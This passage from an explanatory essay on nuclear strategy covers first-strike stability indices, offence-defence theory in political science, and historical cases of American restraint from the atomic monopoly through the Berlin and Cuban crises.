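|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 three-warhead missiles, p = 0.6 | 900 | 438 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| The same missiles, p = 0.9 | 900 | 24 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| p = 0.6, plus 1,000 warheads that nobody can find | 1,900 | 1,438 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
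| As above, but an attacker can destroy 90 per cent of the hidden warheads | 1,900 | 538 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.43 |

If peace involves no losses, the last column gives the probability of enemy attack above which each government would strike first. In the first case, this threshold is 61 per cent. More accurate warheads reduce it to 21 per cent. Adding 1,000 hidden warheads, all aimed at value targets, to the original forces raises it to 86 per cent. The hidden warheads also limit the effect of greater accuracy, since raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 then lowers the threshold only to 69 per cent. Because the two sides are identical, the RAND method of multiplying their ratios would square each figure, giving 0.37 for the first case and 0.75 for the third.

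The advantage of striking first comes largely from putting several warheads on one missile. In the first case, the attacker fires 2.1 warheads at each enemy missile and destroys an average of 2.6, so it gains from the exchange. If every missile carried a single warhead, each warhead fired would destroy at most 0.6 of an enemy warhead, and the attacker would use up its own warheads faster than it destroyed its enemy's. Canavan finds that the ratio would then be about 1.

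The thresholds are sensitive to Kent's assumption that peace costs nothing. *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (Canavan, 2001) instead gives inaction a cost of L/(1 + L), because a government that never attacks inflicts none of the harm it wants to inflict. With L at 0.5, that cost is a third. Ellsberg's formula, which allows for the cost of peace, then lowers the first threshold from 61 to 14 per cent and the third from 86 to 72 per cent. With the accurate warheads, striking first costs 0.15 and peace costs 0.33, so the government would attack even a rival it knew to be harmless.

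This is the opportunist's motive, and it depends on what L means. A government might want to hurt its enemy once a war has started without regarding the enemy's survival in peacetime as a loss. The thresholds in the table are a better guide for such a government. A peacetime loss of a third seems too high for most governments, since it makes leaving the enemy unharmed a third as bad as losing everything without hitting back.

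### When hidden weapons become vulnerable

The last row of the table shows what happens if hidden warheads suddenly become easy to find. Each side has built 1,000 of them, and then each learns how to destroy 90 per cent of the other's before they can be launched, without using any of its own warheads. The threshold falls from 86 to 43 per cent, below the 61 per cent that applied when neither side had hidden warheads.

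The hidden warheads do more harm than good in this case because whoever strikes first can still use them. The attacker fires all 1,000 at value targets, while the victim has only 100 left to fire back. With these figures, once an attacker can destroy about 59 per cent of the hidden warheads, the two sides are worse off than if they had never built them. A force that makes a crisis safer while it is secure can therefore make the next one more dangerous if it becomes vulnerable, so a state that relies on hidden weapons needs to watch for signs that a rival is learning to find them.

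If only country A makes the breakthrough, its threshold falls from 86 to 51 per cent because an attack would now spare it most of the retaliation. Country B's threshold also falls, to 73 per cent, although B has gained no new ability to attack. A's first strike would do B the same damage as before, but it would now destroy most of the weapons B could use in reply, so B has a reason to fire them early. That reason depends entirely on how much B wants to hurt A. If L were zero, B's threshold would not move, though B would still have more cause to expect an attack.

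### What the RAND team found

*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the late 1980s. According to the RAND memoir, even on an ordinary day, enough of each side's weapons could survive an attack that the other side could not much reduce the damage to itself by striking first. This finding concerns the incentives that the forces created, so it does not show that the Cold War was safe.

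The team also concluded that sending submarines to sea, moving mobile missiles out of their bases and putting more bombers on alert would improve first-strike stability. A side that took these steps would suffer less by waiting, and its enemy would suffer more by attacking. Most people believed that alerts make war more likely, and in 2008 Kent thought they still believed it. Acton warned that dispersal can look like preparation for war. An alert raises the rival's threshold for striking, but it may also raise the rival's estimate of how likely an attack is. Whether the crisis becomes safer depends on which rises more, and the index measures only the threshold. Kent preferred forces that were safe every day, because their safety did not depend on a decision made during a crisis.

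Kent and colleagues found that reducing the number of weapons alone did little for stability and could make it worse. The kinds of weapons and how they were based mattered more than the total. Banning mobile missiles, or cutting the number of submarines without keeping a larger share at sea, would remove weapons that an enemy could not target. In the worked example, giving up the 1,000 hidden warheads would reduce each arsenal from 4,000 to 3,000 and lower the threshold from 86 to 61 per cent. Replacing three-warhead missiles with single-warhead ones would remove 2,000 warheads and raise the threshold to about 100 per cent.

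Even when both sides keep the same mix of weapons, the effect of a cut depends on what governments care about. If each side in the first case goes from 1,000 missiles to 100, while the number of value targets stays the same, the ratio rises from 0.61 to 0.89. But if governments care only about their own losses, so that L is zero, the ratio falls from 0.60 to 0.50. Small arsenals leave most of the enemy's value standing whoever strikes first, so a government that minds this sees little difference between striking first and striking second. A government that cares only about its own losses still suffers about half as much by striking first as by striking second. In either case, though, the absolute benefit of striking first shrinks. When L is zero, striking first saves about 24 per cent of the country's value with 1,000 missiles and about 4 per cent with 100.

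The team found that some cheating on arms-control agreements could improve first-strike stability, because hidden weapons that each side knew the other had, but could not locate, would be safe from attack. This result embarrassed the team, so it chose not to emphasise it. Kent had already met resistance to this way of thinking in about 1985, when a government working group criticised one of his arms-control proposals because it "allowed, and even encouraged" the Soviet Union to make its forces less vulnerable. The group withdrew the criticism only after he protested.

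Kent accepted that first-strike stability conflicted with other American aims. A government that wants to limit damage to itself in a nuclear war is trying to lower its own C1. The promise to defend Western Europe also relied on Soviet fear that a war there would escalate out of control, and removing the incentive to strike first would ease that fear. Paul Davis, a RAND colleague, thought people exaggerated the second conflict. He argues in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989) that the threat to escalate depends much more on the will to carry out even a limited nuclear strike than on the ability to destroy missile silos. An attack on army bases or power grids would probably be just as coercive. He seems right as long as neither side is close to being able to disarm the other. Kent and Thaler extended the method to missile defences in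 *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990).

### How far to trust the figures

The physical parts of the calculation use quantities that engineers can test, such as missile accuracy, but the costs do not. Canavan concedes that a more detailed account of the costs would need facts about preferences and priorities that are "not known or knowable". He also admits that adding damage to oneself and damage to the enemy lacks a sound formal basis, since the two fall on different parties, but he defends the method as simple and plausible.

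Analysts have also turned the costs into an index in different ways. American analysts mostly used either the ratio C1/C2 or the difference C2 − C1, and Canavan reports that these generally gave similar results. The two measures agree in the worked example, where the difference is 0.24 in the first case, 0.57 with accurate warheads and 0.09 with hidden ones. Some Russian analysts used C2 alone. By that measure, the hidden warheads make matters slightly worse, because C2 rises from 0.61 to 0.65 as each side faces a larger attack. The ratio is a better guide to the temptation to strike first, since striking first does not spare a government a loss that it would suffer either way. But C2 alone shows that a more stable balance can also mean a more destructive war.

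O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, counts about three dozen quantitative papers on whether missile defences in space would increase the temptation to strike first. He thinks many of these papers lacked the game theory techniques the problem required, and that their models contained fatal inconsistencies.

Kent normally used the index to compare one set of forces with another. It is not a probability of war, because even the threshold for one side does not show how likely a crisis is or what that side's government will believe when one comes. Kent thought the wider problem of crisis stability could not be quantified.

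Davis goes further and argues that analysts overemphasise weapons relative to how people reason under pressure. He wrote short scenarios that ended plausibly in a nuclear first strike, then compared them with research on errors in human judgement. In most of the scenarios, leaders acted out of desperation and fatalism, more because they felt compelled to than because they saw an advantage. Three beliefs recurred in different forms: that total war was inevitable and close, that the enemy would almost certainly strike if they did not, and that going second would be much worse than going first.

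The first two beliefs are about the probability of attack and the third is about costs, so they fit the threshold formula better than Davis's criticism might suggest. He argues that a frightened leader may arrive at them without good evidence. A leader may dwell on the worst case when rejecting one option and on the best case when seizing on another, whereas peacetime analysts tend to use averages. Military commanders given authority to launch might also think mainly about completing their mission, such as destroying the enemy, which would raise L.

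Human judgement can also make a crisis safer than one would expect from the figures. Davis notes that technical calculations seldom impress political leaders, and that most leaders care enormously about avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their country. In the worked example with hidden warheads, the side that strikes first loses 76 per cent of what it values and the side that strikes second loses 85 per cent. A leader who regarded either loss as the end of the nation would see no reason to rush to strike first. Davis therefore wanted leaders to hear constantly that even a first strike could not save their country.

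### The option to back down

The ratio C1/C2 compares striking with waiting, but a government in a crisis can often concede instead. Suppose it would lose 60 by striking first, 100 by being struck first and 20 by conceding. If its only options were to strike or wait, it should strike once it thinks an enemy attack is more than 60 per cent likely. But if conceding would end the danger, that is always better than striking, and better than waiting once an attack is more than 20 per cent likely. As this government becomes more afraid of an attack, it will therefore concede rather than strike.

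First-strike advantages need not make a crisis unstable. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studies games in which striking first is better than striking second and yet nobody strikes. He identifies four general conditions that together guarantee this result, and concludes that the usual argument focuses "too narrowly on first-strike advantages". As O'Neill points out, the guarantee covers only escalation with complete information, where each side knows the other's options and how it values the outcomes. Governments in a real crisis rarely know this much.

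The guarantee also assumes only two nuclear powers. *Stability and the lack of control* (Powell, 2009), a chapter from a 1990 book, considers more than two. With M powers, a crisis is still completely stable if the threshold for striking first is above (M − 1)/M, which is about 67 per cent for three powers and 80 per cent for five.

One way to understand the figure is to imagine that war is certain and that each of three powers is equally likely to start it. Each then sees a two-thirds chance that one of the others will strike. If a government attacks only when it thinks that chance is higher than two-thirds, the three cannot all be frightened enough at once. At least one will hold back, which leaves the others with less to fear. By this test, a threshold of 61 per cent is too low and one of 86 per cent is high enough. Failing the test does not mean that war is likely, because Powell's conditions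 are sufficient for stability but may not be necessary.

Backing down does not help if the concession would be worse than a nuclear war, or if the rival would attack anyway. It also does not help if leaders wrongly believe either of these things, as they would if they shared the fatalism that Davis describes.

Doubt about who would strike first can also keep both sides out of a confrontation. In Canavan's 2001 model, each side decides whether to enter a confrontation before knowing which of them will get the first chance to strike. In one example, a side's loss is 0.33 if it strikes first, 0.74 if it is struck first and 0.38 if it stays out. A side that was certain of going first would enter and attack. If the chances are even, the average loss from entering is about 0.54, so both stay out. Both continue to stay out unless one side has more than an 88 per cent chance of striking first. A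 technology that made one side confident of moving first could remove this restraint even if it left the losses from war unchanged.

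## What is the offence-defence balance, and does it cause wars?

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. Political scientists have a theory that war is more likely when attacking is easy and defending is hard. The theory is broader than the RAND index, which compared particular nuclear arsenals, because it covers armies and fortresses as well as missiles. It explains attacks mainly by the prospect of winning, whereas the argument that safety invites attack explains them by the prospect of escaping retaliation.

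### The security dilemma

Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gave the theory its standard form. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states seldom have such harmless options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a fleet, Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, complained that it would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. He was right about invasion, but the British often overlooked how exposed German trade already was.

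Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If a state can offset each extra dollar of its rival's attacking forces for 50 cents, an arms build-up fades out, because each reaction is half the size of the one before. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.50, each reaction is larger than the last.

The other question is whether states can tell forces meant for defence from forces meant for attack. A line of forts and fixed guns, for example, can stop an invader but cannot occupy a neighbour's land. When the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise one another, and they get some warning when a rival starts to buy offensive weapons.

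It is often hard to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked that a weapon is offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you are looking at. Tanks led the German attack on France in 1940, but a concentrated French tank reserve could have cut that attack off. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive. Forts can also help an aggressor by guarding one border while its army crosses another. Jervis concedes that no clean definition exists, but he thinks people can still judge whether a weapon is more useful for attack or for defence. More pessimistic realists doubt that this helps much because, as *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) notes, aggressors have incentives to mislead.

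Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

| Advantage | Can others tell attacking forces from defensive ones? | What follows | Historical example | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | No | Arms races and pressure to strike first | Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | Both sides rely on vulnerable missiles with several warheads each |
| Defence | No | Some rivalry, but peaceful states can usually be safe together | Most periods of history | Both rely on well-protected missiles with one warhead each |
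| Attack | Yes | Aggression is possible, but it gives warning | None; the case is hypothetical | Both rely on submarines, and each could learn to hunt the other's |
| Defence | Yes | Little reason to arm or to hurry | Europe in the 1900s, had its leaders understood their weapons | Both rely on submarines that nobody can find |

Europe before 1914 appears twice because its leaders misjudged their own weapons.

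### What easy conquest is supposed to do

In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If a defender spends $100 billion and an attacker would need $300 billion to take its land, the ratio is 3. If better artillery lets the attacker manage with $150 billion, the ratio falls to 1.5, and conquest becomes easier although it still costs more than defence. An attacker with $200 billion to spend would now succeed where it would have failed before. An attacker with $400 billion would succeed in either case because it is so much richer than the defender. The ratio can also change as both sides spend more.

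People often confuse the offence-defence balance with the strength of one state. A technology may seem to favour attack only because one side has mastered it and the other has not. Germany worked out how to use tanks before its rivals did in the 1930s, and many historians therefore call the period one of offensive advantage. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, objects that Germany's lead changed the balance of power, not the offence-defence balance. By the 1970s NATO and the Warsaw Pact both had large tank armies in Europe, and the usual view was that defence had the advantage.

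The fullest account of why easy conquest should cause war comes from Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*. By "offence dominant" he means only that conquest is easier than usual, since it is almost never easier than defence. He lists ten effects:

- even moderate governments see opportunities to expand;
- insecure states expand to gain borders they can defend;
- states resist one another's gains more fiercely;
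- striking first brings a larger reward;
- a state that expects to decline has more reason to fight now;
- governments present rivals with faits accomplis, sudden moves that the rival must either accept or fight over;
- they negotiate less and settle fewer disputes;
- they keep more secrets, which leads to miscalculation;
- they build up arms faster;
- they adopt offensive plans and doctrines, which make conquest easier still.

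This list includes the opportunistic, preemptive and preventive motives, and partly covers immunity from retaliation. Van Evera argues that an aggressor has less to fear from reprisals when conquest is easy, because a decisive victory leaves the victim unable to hit back later. This does not hold against a nuclear-armed victim, which could lose all its territory and still destroy the attacker's cities.

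### Conquest, haste and immunity

Easy conquest is different from an advantage in moving first. Jervis asks whether a dollar spent on attack buys more than a dollar spent on defence, which mostly affects arms races. He separately asks whether a state with a given set of forces does better to attack or to wait, which mostly affects crises.

Ease of conquest and the advantage of striking first differ most clearly in the nuclear case. Two countries with vulnerable multi-warhead missiles, like those in Canavan's example, could not occupy each other, yet each would gain by firing first. Conquest can also be easy when striking first brings no advantage. Suppose an attacker needs only 20 per cent more troops than the defender, but surprise gains it nothing because both armies are always ready. A state with that margin can conquer its neighbour as easily next month as today. The neighbour has good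 reason to arm, but a crisis gives neither state a reason to rush to attack.

In land warfare, easy conquest and an advantage to striking first often go together, and Van Evera explains why. If two armies are equal in size and a surprise attack destroys half of one, the attacker has a two-to-one advantage. That is enough to win the war if conquest requires a ratio of 1.5 to one, but it gains the attacker little if conquest requires three to one.

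Immunity from retaliation could make war more likely without changing the offence-defence balance. Fearon gives the example of an effective missile defence. If it reduced the harm from war equally for attackers and defenders, the relative value of attacking and defending would stay the same, but both sides would have less to lose from war.

Jervis noticed that states that are hard to destroy can usually risk trusting others and waiting for clear evidence of a threat, but a state that is invulnerable because it is stronger than its neighbours can use its safety to exploit them. He thought the best arrangement was one in which a state could survive being cheated but would still suffer badly if cooperation broke down, so that its safety would protect it without letting it threaten anyone.

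### Why retaliation works like a strong defence

Jervis argues that a secure ability to retaliate has the same effects as a dominant defence, even though nobody can defend a city against a large nuclear attack. It makes attack pointless and gives neither side a reason to hurry in a crisis, and both sides can have it at once. It is also fairly cheap. In 1978 the United States spent less than one per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack, and a state could offset its rival's spending on a first-strike capability by spending much less on protecting its own weapons.

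Missile submarines are hard to find, and their missiles are of little use against other submarines. Missiles in silos can destroy other missiles in silos, so each side has to worry when the other builds more. If both countries relied on submarines instead, each could build as many as it liked without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. Missile shields and submarine-hunting forces would threaten that ability, so Jervis classes them as offensive even though they protect cities.

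Nuclear retaliation is only partly comparable to defence, because an attacker that misjudges a nuclear rival may be destroyed, while an army that fails to break through a line of forts can retreat. The protection also depends on how a country deploys its weapons. Fearon points out that the same bombs would favour the attacker if countries kept them on bombers crowded together at exposed airfields. Any technology that makes retaliatory forces vulnerable would therefore move a nuclear rivalry from the safest of the four worlds towards the most dangerous, even if it did not help an army take ground.

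### Can anyone measure the balance?

Critics have attacked the concept since the 1980s. In 1984 the political scientist Jack Levy reviewed its definitions and found no agreement among them. Some scholars meant the ease of taking territory, others the character of weapons, others the resources an attacker needed, and others the incentive to strike first. A single weapon can favour the attacker under one definition but not under another. For example, artillery that devastated whatever land the armies fought over would make attacking more attractive than defending, since the attacker fights on someone else's land, but it would not make that land easier to take. It might even reduce the risk of war by making war more destructive.

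Van Evera defines the balance so broadly that it includes geography, social structure and even diplomacy, such as whether other powers will come to a victim's aid. Several critics replied that this brings the theory close to the tautology that there is less aggression when states act to prevent it. Fearon adds that Van Evera's explanation of European history after 1815 relies almost entirely on British and later German diplomacy, and hardly at all on weapons.

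Keir Lieber took the opposite course in 2000, testing a narrow version in which only technology counts, and concluded that it fails too. It may fail because some weapons are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. A tank can break a line or restore one, and observers now have similar trouble classifying the drones in Ukraine. Stephen Biddle argues that how armies use their forces matters most. A defender who holds several lines in depth, gives ground and keeps reserves for a counterattack can stop an army that would have broken a single line. If skill matters more than equipment, the balance differs for every pair of armies, and nobody can say that an entire period favoured attack.

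Defenders of the theory have conceded some points. Glaser and Kaufmann say that analysts do not need to sort weapons into offensive and defensive types, because they can estimate the ratio of forces an attack would require, as military planners already do. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, compares the balance to inflation, which economists measure with an arbitrary basket of goods because an imperfect measure is better than none. He proposes a yearly exercise at the American army's training centre in California. One commander would get a fixed sum to buy weapons and troops and hold a position. Another would get steadily larger sums to attack it, until the attack succeeded, say, 70 per cent of the time. The sum the attacker needed would be that year's measure of the balance.

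The exercise would separate technology from most other influences, but Lynn-Jones admits it could not be used to work out the balance in past centuries or what leaders believed about it. He thinks most of the standard criticisms fail, but he recommends that scholars stop looking for a single balance and accept that they have several theories. That seems right, although it limits what the theories can explain. A ratio worked out for two particular countries may be a good guide to their relations, but it cannot easily explain why one century had more wars than another.

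### 1914

The First World War is the theory's main example. Bismarck's wars of the 1860s and 1870-71 had been short and decisive, with fairly light losses, and European leaders expected the next war to be the same. They secured allies in advance, because they thought there would be no time to find them once fighting began, and they matched one another's military budgets. When war looked likely, the armies on both sides believed that whoever moved first could drive deep enough to disrupt the enemy's mobilisation. Jervis argues that this belief makes it hard to say whether Germany fought to expand or to protect a weakening position, since attack looked like the best way to do either.

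The leaders of 1914 wrongly believed that their weapons favoured attack. Trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage, and the armies fought to a deadlock with enormous casualties. Jervis writes that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches, which each side could have done without alarming the other. Van Evera concludes more generally that believing conquest is easy has the same effects as conquest actually being easy. He finds that the perceived balance has mattered more than the actual one, and that offensive advantages are more often imagined than real.

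In the 1914 crisis, navies knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns made it nearly impossible to destroy a fleet in harbour. Each navy therefore prepared to defend itself, and they did not race to mobilise as the armies did. The armies and navies served the same governments in the same quarrels, so the difference probably came from what each service believed about the advantage of moving first.

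This is good evidence that such beliefs hurried the armies into war, but weaker evidence that they caused it. Belief in the offensive was especially strong after 1890, yet Europe's great powers stayed at peace with one another for 24 more years. Jervis admits that his theory cannot easily explain how they got through the earlier crises without war. Nor did everyone expect an easy victory. Both Grey and Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, feared what a war would bring. Scholars also took many of their hypotheses from 1914, as Fearon complains, and then tested them on the same case.

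Before the Second World War, by contrast, Britain and France expected defence to dominate again, so they armed slowly and felt little need for tight alliances. They also assumed that no sane German leader would risk another war like the First. In September 1939 their armies took up defensive positions and never seriously considered attacking while the Germans were busy in Poland. Faith in the defence removed the pressure to preempt, but it did not restrain a government that wanted conquest, and it may have made that government's opponents too slow to stop it.

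### What the models add

Formal models help to show which effects follow from easy conquest alone. In Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, two equal states choose in each round whether to build one unit of arms and whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least m times as many arms as the defender, and striking first brings no advantage of its own. The states arm until neither could win by secretly building one more unit, which happens at the first whole number above

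1 / (m − 1)

If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, each state builds one unit. At two to one each builds two, at one and a half to one three, and at 1.1 to one eleven. As m approaches 1, the number of units grows without limit. Easier conquest therefore first makes peace more expensive. In a fuller version of the model, it leads to war when the states would rather fight at once than pay for the arms. Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) describes how this spending can reinforce itself. Money spent on deterrence makes peace less valuable to a state, which makes attack relatively more tempting, so its rival has to arm further.

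In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) extend this approach to ask how well off states are when they fight. States do best when defence is very strong, because peace is then secure and cheap. They do worst when neither attack nor defence has a large advantage, because deterrence then takes heavy spending and wars are long. When attack is very strong, war is likely but short, and the winner no longer has a rival to arm against. Suppose two equal states each produce 100 a year. Peace leaves each with 90 if deterrence costs 10, but only 60 if it costs 40. If each is equally likely to win a quick war that leaves the winner with 140 a year and the loser with nothing, war is worth 70 to each on average, which is worse than the cheap peace but better than the costly one. One of the paper's examples is the state of Qin's unification of China in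 a nine-year campaign, after more than two centuries of war.

The result depends on averaging the winner's gains with the loser's destruction. A state might weigh a war that way beforehand, but the people it governs would not see it that way afterwards. The result also holds only if the war is quick. Bressler and colleagues warn that leaders have often overestimated the strength of the offensive, and they list wars that attackers expected to win quickly but that lasted years, from Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592 to Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980. The argument does not support a nuclear first strike, since surviving weapons could make even a short war ruinous for the winner.

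Fearon's arming model leaves out any advantage in moving first, but in the model of Bressler and colleagues, a strong offence means that a state is more likely to win a war by attacking than by defending. Baliga and Sjöström's account of spreading fear depends on such an advantage. Suppose two states each lose 40 if they attack at the same time. If a state that waits while the other attacks loses 60, a government that expects an attack does better to attack too, so its fear makes it a danger to others. If the waiting state loses only 30, perhaps because it can end the fighting by giving up some disputed ground, expecting an attack is no reason to launch one. Fear can therefore push peaceful governments into war even where conquest is hard, if waiting is worse than attacking, and it may not do so even where conquest is easy.

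### The longer record

Some broad facts fit the theory. Distance favours the defender, and of the 67 wars between states since 1815 in one standard dataset, 59 were between countries that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them. The major powers have also avoided war with one another for most of the nuclear age. But neighbours have more to quarrel about, and the decline in wars between great powers began long before 1945.

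Fearon looked for a more direct test in how warfare changed over time. He inferred the balance from how wars were fought, taking long wars of attrition as a sign of strong defence and short, decisive wars as a sign of strong offence. From 1648 to 1789, armies spent much of their time besieging fortresses, and the median war involving a great power lasted four years. From 1815 to 1913, the median was less than ten months. On the standard theory, the later period should have had more wars, but it had far fewer between great powers, with four compared with 20, or 0.04 a year compared with 0.14.

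His explanation is that a strong offence makes war riskier for the people who start it. A king who loses a war gives up a border town when defence dominates, but may lose his throne when armies can march to the capital. Suppose a government values its share of a region at the square root of that share, so that a loss hurts it more than an equal gain helps. A war with equal chances of total victory and total defeat is worth 0.5 to it, the same as keeping a quarter of the region in peace. If a stalemate that leaves it with half the region is a third, equally likely result, war is worth 0.57, the same as keeping about a third. The government will therefore accept a worse settlement to avoid the more decisive war. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no great-power monarch lost his throne after a war, whereas between 1815 and 1975, 44 per cent of the regimes that started a war and lost it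 fell violently.

Van Evera accepts this logic but replies that very few leaders in history have argued for caution because the offence was strong. Fearon's measure also has a weakness, which is that it covers only the wars governments chose to fight. Great powers that started wars won slightly more than half of them before 1800 and about 74 per cent in the nineteenth century, so some of the later wars may have been short because attackers chose them more carefully. Four wars are also a small sample, and the diplomatic settlement of 1815 was probably responsible for some of the peace.

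In *Offense-Defense Theory*, Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005) statistically modelled how many wars and militarised disputes (confrontations in which states threaten, display or use force) occurred across the international system over time. They tested whether shifts in the balance changed these numbers, and whether the balance explained conflict better than rival theories did. The results cast doubt on both claims, and other theories had important explanatory power. This kind of test uses a single balance for the whole world at any given time, so the results are strong evidence against the claim that the balance is a general explanation of war and peace. They are much weaker evidence about two rivals whose own forces are vulnerable to each other.

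In Fearon's dataset of wars since 1815, Britain ties with Russia for second place with 19 each, behind France with 22, although the standard theory implies that the Channel's protection should have made Britain among the more peaceful powers. Germany, which had the most exposed borders of any major power in Europe, fought fewer than half as many wars as any of these three. Most of the British, French and Russian wars took place at the edges of their empires, against enemies who could not reach London, Paris or St Petersburg.

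## Have states that were safe from retaliation attacked more often?

The imperial wars of Britain, France and Russia suggest that states attack more readily when their victims cannot hit back, but most of those victims were also much weaker, so the attackers may have been drawn by the prospect of an easy victory rather than by safety. A better test is a state that faced a strong rival but had little to fear from attacks on its own territory. The United States came closest after 1945. It alone had nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and for a few years after that Soviet bombers could barely reach American cities.

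The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in those years. But it had already carried out the only nuclear attacks in history, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, when Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and Japan had been at war since 1941, so the bombings suggest that safety from retaliation makes escalation easier, not that it starts wars.

### The American monopoly

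Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000) shows that American military planners of the late 1940s thought more about winning a war than about deterring one. Nobody had a reliable defence against bombers, so many officers concluded that the best protection was to destroy them before they took off.

This idea reached the White House. In December 1947 the board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" and prepare to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed the relevant paragraphs so that Truman would consider them carefully. James Forrestal, the defence secretary, explained in a covering letter that the proposal would mean redefining aggression by law and making it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation",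 his term for a strike to forestall an atomic attack.

Some officials said the same in public. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, said that the country should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Orvil Anderson, the general in charge of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview that year, and the air force chief of staff removed him from his post. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that the philosopher Bertrand Russell also publicly supported a form of preventive war in the early post-war years. Truman, who wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", rejected the idea.

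A shortage of bombs explains some of the restraint. The United States had nine in the middle of 1946 and about 50 two years later. Planners also doubted that an attack would work. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that bombing 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not break the public's will, and might unite people behind their government.

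The danger to Western Europe also restrained the United States. By 1948 American planners hoped, at best, for a fighting retreat to the Rhine. Their first plan for a war with the Soviet Union, in 1946, had included mobilising for an invasion in case bombing was not enough. By attacking, the United States would therefore have risked losing Western Europe or fighting another long land war, even though it was fairly safe from nuclear retaliation.

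The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon, gives more weight to morality. It says a strong American aversion to starting wars was probably the most important reason the country did not exploit its monopoly. It also credits the diplomat George Kennan's argument that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler, which gave the government a reason to wait.

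By the time of the fullest surviving discussions, officials were mostly giving practical reasons for restraint. At the National Security Council meeting of 21 December 1954, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that "of course" they had ruled out preventive war. He then considered a milder proposal to use American atomic superiority to break up the Soviet alliance with China and Eastern Europe. He thought this would probably lead to general war and that, even if it did not, it would leave the Soviet nuclear force untouched and America's allies would desert. In another discussion, which the State Department has published, he reasoned that only action against Russia itself could stop its atomic growth. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey agreed that an aggressive policy would lose the allies and was not worth the risk.

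Officials who gave practical arguments may also have had moral motives, since anyone who had already dismissed preventive war as unthinkable had no need to explain why. Moral and practical reasons also overlapped, because allies had moral objections of their own. Dulles (1953) recorded a warning from Winston Churchill and Anthony Eden that American atomic action might be "morally repellant to most of the world". In December 1954, the National Security Council discussed a draft policy under which the United States and its allies were to reject preventive war. A bracketed passage added that if Soviet leaders concluded the United States was bent on war, they might start one themselves. A later National Security Council paper repeated that preventive war was unacceptable to the United States and its major allies.

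The United States was safe from serious retaliation for only a short period, until about 1953, although it kept its superiority after that. In October 1953 the National Security Council adopted a paper warning that Soviet bombers could already do serious damage to the United States by flying one-way missions. The 1954 draft projected that the Soviet Union would be able to strike a crippling blow within about five years. Later in the decade, according to a document at the National Security Archive, Dulles questioned whether the country could survive a massive use of nuclear weapons.

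The years from 1950 to 1953 are the most informative, because American bombs were no longer scarce and the Soviet Union still had little ability to hit the United States. For most of that time American troops were fighting a Chinese army in Korea, and Truman did not use the bomb even though China had no nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that fear of nuclear retaliation against the homeland was not the only thing that stopped him.

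But eight years of restraint by one country cannot show that safety has no effect. A state with a 10 per cent chance of attacking each year would have a 43 per cent chance of going eight years without attacking. The American record is therefore strong evidence against the claim that safety makes attack almost certain, but only slight evidence against the claim that it adds to the risk.

### Berlin and Cuba

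*America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the American official Paul Nitze, calls Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962 the only two genuine nuclear crises of the Cold War. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons during both. Ruscoe (2019), in *Prying the Bond that Ties*, dates the decline of its dominance to the late 1960s.

The first-strike plan that officials drew up during the Berlin crisis relied on new intelligence that the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles. A small force of American bombers was to destroy those missiles and the Soviet bomber bases before they could be used. Kennedy took the idea seriously enough to question his generals about it that September. Thomas Power, who commanded the American bombers, advised striking first if general war was inevitable. But the planners could not rule out millions of American deaths if a few Soviet weapons survived,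 and Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe could have killed many more people there.

In the Cuban crisis, Kennedy's advisers mainly debated a conventional air strike on the missile sites, an invasion and a blockade. On 21 October his generals told him that an air strike would destroy at most about 90 per cent of the missiles they had found. Those were good odds for a military operation, but he chose the blockade. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

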